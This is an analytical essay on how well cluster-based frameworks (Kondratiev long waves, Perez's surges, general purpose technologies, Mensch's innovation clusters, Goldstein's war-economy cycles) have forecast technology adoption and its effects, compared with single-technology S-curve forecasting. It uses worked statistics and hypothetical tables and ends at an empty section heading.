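# Forecasting technologies in clusters or one at a time: the record on adoption and effects

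## What cluster framings claim and how to test them

Technological forecasters try to predict when a technology will become possible, how fast people will adopt it, and how its use will affect the economy and society. Some make a separate forecast for each technology, based on its own record (sales, costs, performance) or the judgement of people who know it well. Others first classify the technology, grouping it with, say, the railway and the electric motor, and expect it to do what earlier members of the group did. A cluster framing is any account that bases its forecast on such a group, whether the group is a wave, a paradigm or a general class.

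People forecast artificial intelligence both on its own and as part of a group of technologies. One writer extends a curve of test scores, while another asks how long factories took to make good use of electricity. A group offers a long record when the technology itself has hardly any, but the forecaster has a lot of freedom in choosing the group. People have forecast in both ways for about a century, so we can check how well they did. To do that, we need to be clear about what the cluster framings claim, because the three main ones make rather different claims.

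### Waves, paradigms and general purpose technologies

The oldest cluster framing is the long wave, a supposed cycle of faster and slower economic growth lasting about 40 to 60 years. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev made the first systematic case for it in 1925. According to *Technological innovation and long waves* (Rosenberg, 1994), his data covered prices, interest rates, wages, foreign trade, production and consumption in Britain, France and, to a lesser extent, the United States. Kondratiev removed the trend from such series, and what remained seemed to rise and fall about every fifty years.

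Technology has no special place in that finding, but the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave it one in *Business Cycles* (1939). In his account, a radical innovation opens a new industry, imitators swarm in, older firms lose their markets, and the whole economy speeds up and then slows. Silverberg (2003), in a review of the field called *Long Waves*, complains that later writers credited Schumpeter with many claims he never made. Schumpeter thought a single innovation could drive a wave if it was radical enough, and he did not hold that unrelated radical innovations bunch together every fifty years. He also did not think the period was constant, although he used a tidy scheme of three cycles for the rest of the book.

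Carlota Perez, working partly with the economist Christopher Freeman, shifted attention from growth figures to the technologies themselves. Perez (2009), *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, describes how innovations link into systems, as television did with broadcasting equipment, advertising and repair shops. A technological revolution is a set of such systems that draw on the same skills and suppliers and are often each other's best customers. The techno-economic paradigm that accompanies it is a shared model of best practice for organising a business and getting the most out of the new technologies, which firms far outside the new industries also come to copy. Perez counts five revolutions and dates each from a "big bang": Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the *Rocket* locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steel plant in 1875, the Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor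 in 1971. She calls the spread of each revolution a great surge of development, and explicitly breaks with Kondratiev and Schumpeter because she is no longer trying to explain the ups and downs of GDP.

The concept of a general purpose technology comes from a different branch of economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, list three properties: many sectors use the technology as an input, it keeps improving, and its progress makes research and development in those sectors more productive. Their best illustration is the electric motor, which supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Electric motors made power cheaper. Putting one on each machine also let factory owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, whereas steam had forced them to group machines around belts and shafts.

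These framings differ in how much they tell a forecaster about timing. The long wave gives dates, the paradigm gives an order of events with loose dates, and the general purpose technology, strictly read, gives only a mechanism that implies no dates. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey review the formal models and find that only an early generation made a productivity slowdown and a later surge inevitable, and that theorists had designed those models to produce that pattern. Later models allow a slowdown without requiring one. Their historical counterexample is the laser, which meets their criteria for a general purpose technology because it is used everywhere from astronomy to shop tills, yet it fitted into the existing economy without causing great disruption.

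### Three claims and three dates

Writers on waves tend to run three claims together: that major technologies arrive together, that they spread together, and that their economic effects follow a fixed sequence. Clifford Wymbs's encyclopedia entry *Long Waves* has all of them in a few paragraphs. Innovations cluster in the "Winter" of a depression, society absorbs them along S-shaped paths in the three seasons that follow, and each season has its proper length. (The lengths add up to between 70 and 78 years, against the fifty to sixty that the entry reports for Kondratiev's cycles.)

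Any of the claims could hold without the others. The bunching of inventions looks roughly random in the statistical tests Silverberg reviews, but inventions that appear at random might still spread together because they depend on the same infrastructure. Perez points out that radios and vacuum cleaners spread much more easily once houses had electricity for lighting. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution*, a study from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, reports regular and correlated diffusion within groups of related technologies, but adds that the breaks between groups are not sharp and the clustering is not very rigid. In Silverberg's narrower summary of this line of work, transport and energy infrastructures often took about fifty years to spread and followed one another at intervals of about fifty years, while other technologies spread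 much faster and at irregular intervals. So even if the pattern is real, the spacing of canals, railways and roads is a poor guide to the spread of a consumer product.

The economist Simon Kuznets recognized in 1940 why innovations do not automatically produce joint effects. If they arrive at random and spread at very different speeds, their effects should blur together and leave no wave. The usual reply is that investment in a few very large infrastructures outweighs everything else. That may be right, but it weakens the case for studying clusters, since a forecaster who believed it could study the dominant infrastructure and ignore the rest of the group. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* offers a related answer, which is to accept that technological development is uneven and, if necessary, give up the idea of a long wave.

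A forecast can also concern when a capability exists, when people adopt it, or when its effects show, and these dates can be very far apart. Perez notes that air conditioning in cars took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90% of American production, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. She argues that suppliers and customers are already prepared for a product that arrives late in a mature system. The lag from adoption to effects is less clear. Silverberg reports from his work with Doris Lehnert that a measure of innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same years, but predicted it very well 20 to 30 years later.

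Someone could therefore be right about when a capability arrives and wrong by a generation about when it affects productivity. Unless the forecaster says which date is meant, readers can score the forecast as a hit or a miss depending on whether they are sympathetic to it. Even the capability date can be uncertain. Bekar and colleagues are sure that the electronic computer was not a general purpose technology in 1950 and was one in 1990, but they think it is debatable when it became one.

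### One technology, one curve

Someone forecasting technologies one at a time can use several tools, including expert opinion and experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount produced so far. The standard tool for forecasting diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users, is the S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) traces the S-curve's use in this field to Zvi Griliches in 1957 and Edwin Mansfield in 1961.

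The usual form is the logistic curve. Suppose that growth depends both on how many people already use the thing and on how much room remains:

dF/dt = b F (1 − F/K)

Here F is the level of use, K is the ceiling and b is the growth rate at the start, when there is still plenty of room. The solution is

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends a rearrangement that makes the curve easier to spot in data. Divide the users by those still to come, and the ratio F/(K − F) equals exp(b(t − t₀)), a plain exponential, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

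The same ratio also gives the time a transition takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Over that range the ratio grows 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. With b = 0.3 a year, this takes ln(81)/0.3, or about 14.6 years. The time doesn't depend on the ceiling or the midpoint.

All of this works nicely once K is known, and early on K is just what nobody knows. Turn the formula upside down:

1/F = 1/K + c exp(−bt)

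with c a constant that sets the starting level. When use stands at 2% of the ceiling, the term 1/K makes up 2% of the left-hand side, and ordinary measurement error will bury it. Take two household products, both with b = 0.3 and with almost the same start. One will end up in every home, and the other in half of them.

| Year | Ceiling 100% of homes | Ceiling 50% of homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
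| 5 | 1.10% | 1.09% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 33% |
| 30 | 95% | 49% |

The gap grows from 0.2 percentage points after ten years of sales, which is too small for any household survey to detect reliably, to 17 points after twenty years.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data can fail to reveal the ceiling even without noise. The table assumes that growth starts to slow, very slightly, from the first user onwards. If growth is instead purely exponential until use reaches half the ceiling, curves with different ceilings coincide exactly up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements would not distinguish them. This is a realistic concern for technology, because the early data come entirely from enthusiasts, and the majority may behave quite differently. Sandberg and colleagues also repeatedly fitted curves to a simulated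 epidemic as it unfolded. Until the real turning point came, the fits kept placing it close to the day of the forecast.

According to *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of forecasting methods, curve-fitting programs are biased toward curves that flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. The classic example is Raymond Pearl's logistic curve for the US population. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) reports that in 1924 Pearl fitted the curve to census figures from 1790 to 1910 and got an upper limit of 197 million people. The 2020 census counted 331 million.

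A logistic fit can estimate the ceiling more precisely when the data cover most of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to the cumulative output of American crude oil from the traditional method of extraction. The data cover 85% of the curve, so little growth was left to forecast, and the uncertainty on the ceiling is only ±2.8% at 95% confidence. That ceiling applies only to the traditional method, not to American oil output as a whole.

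A group of earlier technologies could help here by providing an estimate of the final adoption level, the one number missing from early data. If nearly all of twenty earlier household appliances had ended up in more than 90% of homes, a forecaster would have some reason to prefer the left-hand column of the table at year five, long before the product's own sales could settle the matter. But this inference depends on whether the new product really belongs with the appliances, which can't be determined from the curve.

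### What a fair test needs

A forecast deserves credit only if its author recorded it before the event and the event could have turned out differently. Some cluster framings fail the second condition by definition. Bekar and colleagues quote the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who define a general purpose technology as one important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact". Under that definition, a forecast that a general purpose technology will transform the economy cannot be wrong, because a technology that did not transform the economy would not qualify as one. Bekar and colleagues reject the definition largely for this reason.

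The forecast must also beat a baseline, the simple guess that anyone could have made, such as "the recent trend continues". A common measure of this is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error) / (baseline's mean squared error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. In a hypothetical example, a technology is in 20% of homes and has lately gained five percentage points a year, so the baseline forecast is 25%, 30% and 35% for the next three years. Two forecasters both correctly expect the growth to speed up.

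| | Outcome | Baseline | Cautious forecast | Bold forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 27% | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Year 2 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 42% |
| Year 3 | 42% | 35% | 46% | 55% |
| Mean squared error | | 20.7 | 11.0 | 86.3 |
| Skill score | | 0 | 0.47 | −3.18 |

The bold forecaster correctly predicted the acceleration, but a straight-line forecast would have been more accurate. In retrospect, people tend to remember that the forecaster foresaw the acceleration and overlook the forecast's larger error.

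Skill scores require numbers, which cluster forecasts often lack. A forecast such as "A new upswing will begin in the 1990s" can instead be judged by how often a randomly chosen date would have done as well. Downturns are common enough that a forecast of some economic crisis within ten years is close to worthless, whatever theory supports it. Even when a forecast is numerical, three yearly figures for one technology amount to little more than a single observation, since a forecast that is too high in the first year will probably be too high in the third.

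When there are no old forecasts to score, the next best test is a hindcast. The analyst gives a method only the data up to 1980, say, and compares its forecasts for later years with what happened. The later data stay out of the calculation, but the analyst already knows how things turned out, and that knowledge may have influenced the choice of method.

### Waves drawn afterwards

Fitting waves to the past is a weaker test than a hindcast, because the analyst holds back no data to check the fit against. It is also easy to find waves this way. Output grows over time, so the analyst has to remove a trend before looking for cycles, and nobody knows the right trend. Silverberg notes that a flexible enough trend can produce almost any long cycle, an objection Edwin Frickey raised against Kondratiev in 1942. Repeatedly smoothing a series with moving averages also creates cycles that were not in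 the data, which statisticians call the Slutzky effect. Detecting a fifty-year cycle takes at least 100 to 200 years of annual data, but world GDP figures start only around 1870.

Even if the swings are real, they need not follow a regular schedule. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, and it produced strong fluctuations lasting 40 to 60 years, with no fixed period.

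The dating is just as loose. *"Structural" cycles in world economic growth* (2017) compares several scholars' chronologies, which start the fifth wave's upswing anywhere from 1990 to 2001. One scholar places the 2008 financial crisis at the start of the fifth wave's downturn, another places it at the end of the fourth's, and others think the fifth upswing was still under way. The paper offers a more objective method, a filter that extracts swings of 32 to 64 years from world growth rates between 1871 and 2015, and finds a "striking concordance" with the earlier datings. But such a filter will return swings of about that length from almost any irregular series, and the earlier datings rely on much of the same economic history, in one case on the same dataset. The method also needs values beyond the last data point, which it creates by mirroring the series about its end, so the finding that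 the fifth upswing was still under way in 2015 depends partly on invented data.

Re-dating is a subtler problem because the reasons for it can be good. Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, explains that the older scheme placed the 1920s in a downswing, although the American economy boomed that decade. She therefore dated the surges by the diffusion of the technologies instead of by GDP, which fit the 1920s much better. The new dates may well be better history, but their fit with the 1920s is no evidence for the scheme, because the 1920s were the reason for the change.

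Perez acknowledges that long waves can be tested statistically, while great surges are "a historical narrative" with "inevitably fuzzy" dates. The gaps between her big bangs are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, so the record by itself would put the next one after 1971 anywhere from 2004 to 2034, a range wide enough to fit almost any candidate. The order of events within a surge can still be tested, provided that someone names the next event before it happens.

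## Mensch's forecast of a surge in basic innovations

Schumpeter's theory of waves required radical innovations to come in clusters, and Kuznets objected in his 1940 review of *Business Cycles* that Schumpeter had not shown this. Kuznets also suspected that the waves existed only in prices, and he saw no convincing reason why innovations should cluster. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, defends the idea of innovation waves but concedes all three points. He remarks in *Innovationsschübe und Lange Wellen* that Schumpeter's only explanation for the clustering was that heroic entrepreneurs also appear in clusters.

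In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch offered a better reason, and a list of innovations to support it, in a book published in English as *Stalemate in Technology*. A basic innovation, in his sense, is one that starts a new industry. While the industry is growing, firms profit from what they already sell, so they improve it and avoid riskier ideas. Eventually the market fills up and the improvements bring in less and less. In *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935*, Mensch and Schnopp describe the economy at this stage as having too many innovations that cut costs and too few that open new markets. Profits fall, and investors who would once have refused a radical project now have no better use for their money. Mensch therefore expected depressions to set off clusters of basic innovations, an idea later writers called the depression-trigger hypothesis.

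Mensch's best evidence was that the underlying inventions were spread more evenly over time than the innovations. His list dates the invention of fluorescent lighting to 1852 and its commercial start to 1934. For television the dates are 1907 and 1936. Roy Rothwell, a researcher on innovation, argued in 1980 that if ideas arrive gradually but reach the market in clusters, something other than the supply of ideas must control the timing. However, the economist Jacob Schmookler had found in patent data that inventive activity follows growing demand, so it should rise in booms. Silverberg suggests that both could be right, since most patents cover small improvements and Mensch was writing about radical innovations.

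### A surge between 1984 and 2000

The theory implied that the slump of the mid-1970s would bring on another surge before the end of the century. In *Society as a Learning System*, Marchetti (1980) used Mensch's list to calculate his own dates for that surge. He sorted the innovations into three waves and fitted an S-curve to each. The midpoints fell in 1828, 1880 and 1937, about 55 years apart, so he put the next one in 1992 or 1993. The time from 10% to 90% of a wave's innovations had shrunk from 47 years to 33 and then 23, each time by a factor of about 1.4, which gave 16 years for the next wave. He therefore expected 10% of the new innovations to be in use by 1984 and 90% by 2000. He guessed that they would launch about 100 new industries.

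Kleinknecht made a looser forecast in 1987. He expected that the 1960s and 1970s would prove to be poor decades for radical innovation and that the 1980s and 1990s would bring a new upsurge.

Marchetti expected the real price of oil to fall sharply within a few years, and it collapsed in 1986, although it had plenty of room to fall because it was close to its record high when he made the forecast. Information technology and genetic engineering, which he considered obvious candidates for the new wave, both became large industries. He also suggested hydrogen-powered aircraft and cars, but neither had become an industry by 2000.

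The surge itself is much harder to check, because checking it requires a list of basic innovations up to 2000 or later, made by the same rules as Mensch's. Without one, the verdict depends on which examples are chosen. The World Wide Web and the lithium-ion battery, which both reached the public in 1991, fit the forecast, but the microprocessor (1971) and genetically engineered insulin (1982) came too early.

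Marchetti's curves also imply a lull between the waves. With about 50 basic innovations in the wave centred on 1937 and 100 in the next, the curves allow for roughly one in the whole world from 1962 to 1972. A list that Haustein and Neuwirth published in 1982, and that Kleinknecht tabulates, has about 14 for those years. Haustein and Neuwirth may have used a laxer standard than Mensch, but even on their list the yearly average for 1962–1972 was only 12% lower than for 1927–1962, a much smaller drop than the curves imply.

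### How to make a list of basic innovations

Mensch drew on a 1958 collection of case histories by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman for the twentieth century. In 1981 the economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete disputed his dates and objected that the collection was never meant as a representative sample, that it dealt more with invention than with innovation, and that Mensch had picked from it somewhat arbitrarily.

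Dating an innovation takes a lot of judgement. For the locomotive, Marchetti reprints the events Mensch could choose from, including a locomotive on rails in 1813, Stephenson's first locomotive factory in 1824 and the opening of the Stockton–Darlington line in 1825. Mensch chose 1824. Choosing 1813 would have put the innovation in a different decade on his chart, which counts innovations by decade.

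Sorting the innovations into waves also takes judgement. Marchetti put the deep-sea cable of 1866 in his first wave but the plaster cast of 1852 in his second. The list gives every innovation equal weight, so the zip fastener and Cinerama, a widescreen film format, each count as much as the transistor.

Clark, Freeman and Soete added to Mensch's list and corrected it. The counts below, from Kleinknecht's German article, show how much difference this made.

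| Years | Mensch's list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–24 | 4 | 2 |
| 1925–29 | 3 | 5 |
| 1930–34 | 7 | 6 |
| 1935–39 | 13 | 12 |
| 1940–44 | 5 | 10 |
| 1945–49 | 3 | 6 |
| 1950–54 | 4 | 6 |

The corrected list still peaks in the late 1930s, but its total for 1940–54 rises from 12 to 22. The cluster therefore continues through the war and into the post-war boom, which fits less well with the idea that depression triggered it. Clark, Freeman and Soete thought that radical projects were too risky for firms to favour in a depression, and that booms were a more likely time for them, if business conditions mattered at all. The corrected list doesn't support that view very well either. They also argued that an innovation's first appearance matters little to the economy, because many years can pass before it spreads.

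Kleinknecht accepted much of the criticism and gave up Mensch's claim that innovations cluster narrowly in the depths of depressions, but he defended the idea of broader waves. He pooled Mensch's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's and one by van Duijn, and counted each innovation once for every list that contained it, so that the least disputed cases counted most. Then he took periods of fast and slow economic growth from an earlier study, moved them back 12 years, and compared the average number of innovations per year in each. From the 1860s on, the averages rose and fell as he expected. In Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone they were 0.86 a year in 1861–1881, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–1927 and 1.44 in 1927–1962. In a separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents, those for products showed a similar though weaker pattern between 1881 and 1962, but those for processes showed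 a different one. He found very little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

### Bunches that chance would produce

Random events bunch too, so the question is whether innovations bunch more than chance would make them. Suppose they arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate of μ a year. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k innovations is

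P(k) = exp(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The variance of this distribution equals its mean. Statisticians call any excess of the variance over the mean overdispersion. Here are three invented decades with 20 innovations each:

| | Innovations per year | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance | 2, 1, 4, 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 0, 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| One surge | 0, 0, 1, 6, 7, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Scattered bumper years | 6, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 1, 4, 0, 1 | 2 | 6.4 |

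The decade with the surge and the decade with scattered bumper years have the same ten yearly numbers in a different order, so their variance is the same. But only in the decade with the surge would this year's number help a forecaster predict next year's.

Overdispersion can also have ordinary causes. If the underlying rate μ changes over time, the variance of the counts is the average of μ plus the variance of μ, so a steady upward trend alone raises the variance above the mean. Counting some innovations several times, as Kleinknecht did, also raises the variance relative to the mean. If every innovation is counted three times, the mean triples but the variance increases ninefold.

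Silverberg considers Kleinknecht's tests invalid. They assume that the counts follow a normal distribution, which fits small whole numbers poorly, and they ignore the rising trend. Dividing the series into periods with a convenient lag may also just select stretches that happened to have high or low counts. Kleinknecht did get much the same result with lags of 10 and 15 years, so the result doesn't depend on using 12, but this doesn't answer the other objections.

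Silverberg and Lehnert ran Poisson tests in 1993 and found a highly significant trend, with the rate of innovation growing by 0.5 to 1% a year depending on the series. Over two centuries, that growth multiplies the rate by 2.7 to 7.3. Removing the trend greatly reduced the overdispersion, but more remained than chance would explain.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined the lists of van Duijn and of Haustein and Neuwirth, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date given for it. They allowed the trend to curve, and compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial one, in which the underlying rate also varies randomly. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so the innovations do cluster. But the clusters did not recur at regular intervals, and a period with many innovations did not make further ones more likely. They concluded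 that writers who explain long waves by clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

### Five cycles in the same counts

Two years later de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, used Silverberg and Verspagen's series, with yearly counts from 1764 to 1976, and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Their model is

μ(t) = exp(a + bt + Σ [cᵢ sin(2πt/Cᵢ) + dᵢ cos(2πt/Cᵢ)])

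where μ(t) is the expected number of innovations in year t, b is the trend and each Cᵢ is the length of a cycle. To find the lengths, they fitted a single cycle of every whole number of years from 1 to 66, picked the five lengths where the fit peaked, and put those into one model.

The two papers disagree mainly because they treat the irregularity in the counts differently. De Groot and Franses used a plain Poisson model, which does not allow for random bunching, so the cycles have to account for it. When counts vary more than a Poisson model assumes, the model also overstates the precision of its estimates. The trend in their model cannot curve on a logarithmic scale, so a very long cycle, such as the 61-year one that repeats only three and a half times in 213 years, may reflect a bend in the trend.

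Another problem is that the cycles came from a search through 66 lengths. A p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least this strong, is valid only if the analyst chose what to test beforehand. Even ignoring the search, the 13- and 34-year cycles are not significant (p = 0.11 and 0.34). The 24-year cycle has p = 0.0046, but 66 independent tries on pure noise would produce a result at least that strong about a quarter of the time. The 61-year cycle, with p = 0.0001, would remain significant after a rough correction for the search, so it is the only one worth taking seriously, subject to the doubts about the trend and the overdispersion.

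De Groot and Franses did not test any of the cycles on later data, although their counts stop 29 years before they published. The 61-year cycle peaked in 1819, 1880 and 1941, so its next peak would have been around 2002, a decade after Marchetti's. The combined cycles also have no fixed relation to the economy. Before about 1850, low points for innovation coincided with low points of the long wave, but from 1883 high points for innovation coincided with the wave's low points. De Groot and Franses say they cannot tell which pattern will hold in future, so even someone who accepted all five cycles would not know whether to expect the next cluster of innovations in a slump or a boom.

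### What a forecaster can do with random bunches

If Silverberg and Verspagen are right, basic innovations cluster, but nobody can predict from past counts when the next cluster will come. The best forecast for any year is then the trend, with a wider margin of error than if innovations arrived independently. If the trend is two basic innovations a year, a Poisson process produces a year with five or more about once in 19 years. A negative binomial model with the same mean and twice the variance produces one about once in nine years, or roughly twice as often.

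People still publish forecasts of when innovations will cluster. *The Surprise that Transforms* (2016) predicts that the next cluster, including artificial intelligence and robotics, will come in the decade after a long-wave peak around 2036. Further advances may well come then, but generative AI was already a mass-market product by 2023.

In Silverberg and Lehnert's work, a measure of innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, but this seems to be a property of their model economy rather than a finding about historical innovation counts. Silverberg says that causation runs from innovation to the economy "at least in their model". The model builds new technologies into machines that firms adopt gradually as profits allow, so some delay follows from its assumptions. A lag is plausible in real economies too, since an innovation that spreads along an S-curve adds most to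 the economy when it is halfway to its ceiling. But the figure of 20 to 30 years needs support from real data before anyone uses it to date a productivity boom.

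## Goldstein's long-wave forecasts of growth, prices and war

Joshua Goldstein, an American scholar of international relations, developed a long-wave theory with six variables. War is at its centre, and innovation, which drives everything in Mensch's theory, is only one of the six. In his book *Long Cycles* (1988) and a conference paper the next year, Goldstein dated the phases of the wave then under way and projected the next ones. Fifteen years later he checked how accurate the projections had been.

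### War and growth take turns

The other variables are production, prices, investment and real wages (wages adjusted for inflation). In the book's chapter *Toward a Theory of Long Waves*, Goldstein explains how production and war affect each other. Governments can afford big wars only after a long period of good growth has filled their treasuries, and growing countries also compete harder for markets and raw materials. A big war then drains the economies that paid for it, so growth falters and the great powers can't afford another for decades.

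Prices mostly follow war, which raises demand and disrupts supply. Wages fail to keep up with prices. Innovation picks up when growth is slow and later helps to revive it, as in Mensch's theory.

These effects take time. Production turns up or down 10 to 15 years before war and prices do, about a quarter of a fifty-year wave, so Goldstein divided the wave into four phases instead of the usual upswing and downswing. His 1989 paper, *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave*, describes them as follows (the question marks are his):

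| Phase | Growth | War and prices | Innovation | Latest dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Rising | Both rising | Stagnant | 1940–68 |
| War, or stagflation | Stagnant | Severe war, fast inflation | Low | 1968–80 |
| Stagnation | Low and uneven | War receding, low inflation | Starting to rise | 1980–95? |
| Rebirth | Picking up | Both low | High | ?1995–2010? |

Goldstein counts the later dates from 1980, when prices peaked in the sense that fast inflation ended. In his idealised wave, production turns up about 12 years after the price peak, innovation peaks after 19 years, war turns up after 21 and prices turn up after about 25. He originally combined four scholars' chronologies in another chapter of the book, *The Long Wave Debate 3*. The last of those chronologies put the peak in 1968. He moved the peak to 1980 after finding that prices and production did not turn together. The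 change is reasonable, since US inflation peaked in 1980, at 13.5%, but it shifted the starting point by a whole phase.

In the 1989 paper he tested the theory with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each variable from the past values of all of them:

x(t) = c + A₁x(t−1) + A₂x(t−2) + … + A₁₂x(t−12) + error

Here x(t) contains the year's figures for war, production, prices and real wages, c is a set of constants, and each A is a four-by-four table of coefficients. Production significantly affected later war, and war significantly affected later production and prices. When Goldstein limited the lags to five years, the link between production and war disappeared, as expected if the effect takes a decade.

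This gives the theory some support, but the test was limited. Each equation has 49 coefficients, estimated from 174 years of data. Those years include only three of Goldstein's peak wars in full (the Napoleonic Wars, the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War) and the last two years of a fourth, the Seven Years' War. He stopped at 1935, partly because his theory already treated the Second World War as an exception. Lags of up to 12 years can show that war follows growth, but not that the whole sequence repeats every fifty years.

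### Forecasts for the 1990s

Goldstein projected a decade of peace and prosperity, and in October 1988 the financial magazine *Barron's* ran an interview with him about the "Nifty '90s". In *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004*, he compares three of his forecasts with American data.

The table below compares his verdicts with baselines available in 1989. The data on growth in real GDP per head come from *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, and those on military spending up to 1989 from *Shares of gross domestic product*. Both series are from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Inflation data come from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*. The outcome for military spending comes from *U.S. Defense Spending*, which uses a narrower measure. By that measure, spending fell from 6.2% of GDP in 1986 to 3.0% in 2000.

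| Forecast | Goldstein's verdict | Baseline in 1989 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth picks up | Steadier, not clearly faster | 2.1% a year, as in 1979–89 | 2.0% a year, 1989–99 |
| Inflation stays low | Correct | 3.7% a year, as in 1983–89 | 3.0% a year, 1989–99 |
| Military spending falls | Correct | Continued fall, from 7.7% of GDP in 1987 to 7.0% in 1989 | Fell by about half by 2000 |

Goldstein recalls that these forecasts went against conventional wisdom. For military spending, this is truer of the book's forecast than of the paper's. When he was revising the book in 1986 and 1987, President Reagan's build-up had taken spending to its peak of 7.7% of GDP, and Goldstein argued that the country could not go on paying for it. By 1989 the share had fallen for two years. A straight line through the figures for 1987 and 1989 reaches about 3.2% in 2000, so simple extrapolation would also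 have forecast a fall of roughly the right size. Goldstein did not foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the book's last chapter, *The Past and the Future*, he thought the Soviet Union might overtake the United States, though he called this debatable.

Goldstein's forecast of low inflation went against the recent trend, since inflation had risen from 1.9% in 1986 to 4.8% in 1989. But a forecast that inflation would return to its average since 1983 would also have been nearly right. Goldstein gave no figure for "low" inflation, so his forecast can't be shown to be more accurate than that one.

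Goldstein's forecasts were weakest on growth. He found that it had become less volatile without clearly speeding up, and wrote, "I am not sure what to make of this stable period". He deserves some credit for describing growth in the stagnation phase, in 1989, as uneven as well as low. On current figures, GDP per head grew by between 1.4% and 3.6% in every year from 1992 to 2000, compared with yearly changes of −2.7% to +6.3% in the previous 22 years. But growth became stable too early to fit his dates, staying between 2.5% and 3.3% every year from 1985 to 1989, in the middle of the supposed stagnation.

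In the abstract of his self-assessment, Goldstein says that investment, innovation and real wages also fitted his scheme, but the paper gives no figures for any of them. He also misquotes his 1989 definition of stagnation, writing that real wages "fall" when the original said they "recover". This may be a slip, but it makes the 1980s look like a better fit, since he had complained in 1989 that American workers were not getting the rises due to them in that phase.

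### Projections from 2005 to 2030

For the next phases of the wave, Goldstein expected inflation to start rising around 2005 and growth to stay strong until it peaked around 2015. A dangerous phase would follow from 2015 to 2030, with war peaking in the late 2020s and prices around 2030. He wrote that he had no particular reason to think the timing would hold so well again, but he considered it a good baseline.

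The growth forecast failed badly. American GDP per head grew by 0.8% a year from 2005 to 2015, and after the financial crisis it did not pass its 2007 level until 2013. The 1989 baseline of 2.1% a year was also much too high, but the forecast of strong growth was no better. After the supposed peak, growth more than doubled to 1.8% a year from 2015 to 2024, and FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* shows the same rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The longer phases in the 1988 book fit no better. Growth averaged 1.9% a year in the downswing that Goldstein dated from 1968 to 1995, and 1.6% in the expected upswing from 1995 to 2019. His theory concerns the leading economies as a group, so American figures are an imperfect test, but he used them to judge his own forecasts.

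Inflation fell after 2005, when Goldstein had forecast that it would rise. It averaged 2.7% a year from 1990 to 2005 and 1.9% from 2005 to 2020. It jumped to 8.0% in 2022 but was back to 2.6% by 2025. Even with that jump, prices rose more slowly in the 20 years after 2005 (2.5% a year) than in the 20 years before (3.0%). The 1989 baseline of 3.7% was also too high, but it didn't imply an upturn in 2005.

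Goldstein did better on the turn in military spending. In 1988 he expected an upswing in war to start between 2000 and 2005, and spending rose from 3.0% of GDP in 2000 to 4.7% in 2010. Neither simple baseline from 1989 would have predicted the rise, because a flat line would have stayed at 7% and the falling straight line would have reached zero in 2009. However, the rise followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which had little to do with great powers refilling their treasuries. Spending also fell back to 3.3% of GDP by 2015, when the dangerous phase was due to begin, and was 3.1% in 2024.

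US defence spending may rise again as a share of GDP. The administration asked Congress for more defence spending in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026). However, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense than the Next 6 Countries* reports an official projection that the share will fall further, from 2.8% in 2026 to 2.4% in 2036.

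Whether war deaths fit Goldstein's forecast depends on which wars are counted. His historical series covers battle deaths in wars between great powers. No two great powers have fought each other openly since the Korean War, so by that measure the upswing had not begun by late 2026. Deaths in all wars rose steeply in the early 2020s, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, which would fit his forecast much better. The Strategy Bridge's *Objects in Mirror are Closer than they Appear* (2019) drew on Goldstein's work to warn of a coming wave of conflict, and its readers could easily take Russia's invasion of Ukraine as confirmation. But in 2004 Goldstein set battle deaths aside as probably obsolete in the nuclear age and used American military spending instead. By that measure, the dangerous phase has so far been quieter than the decade before it.

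### How much a hit can prove
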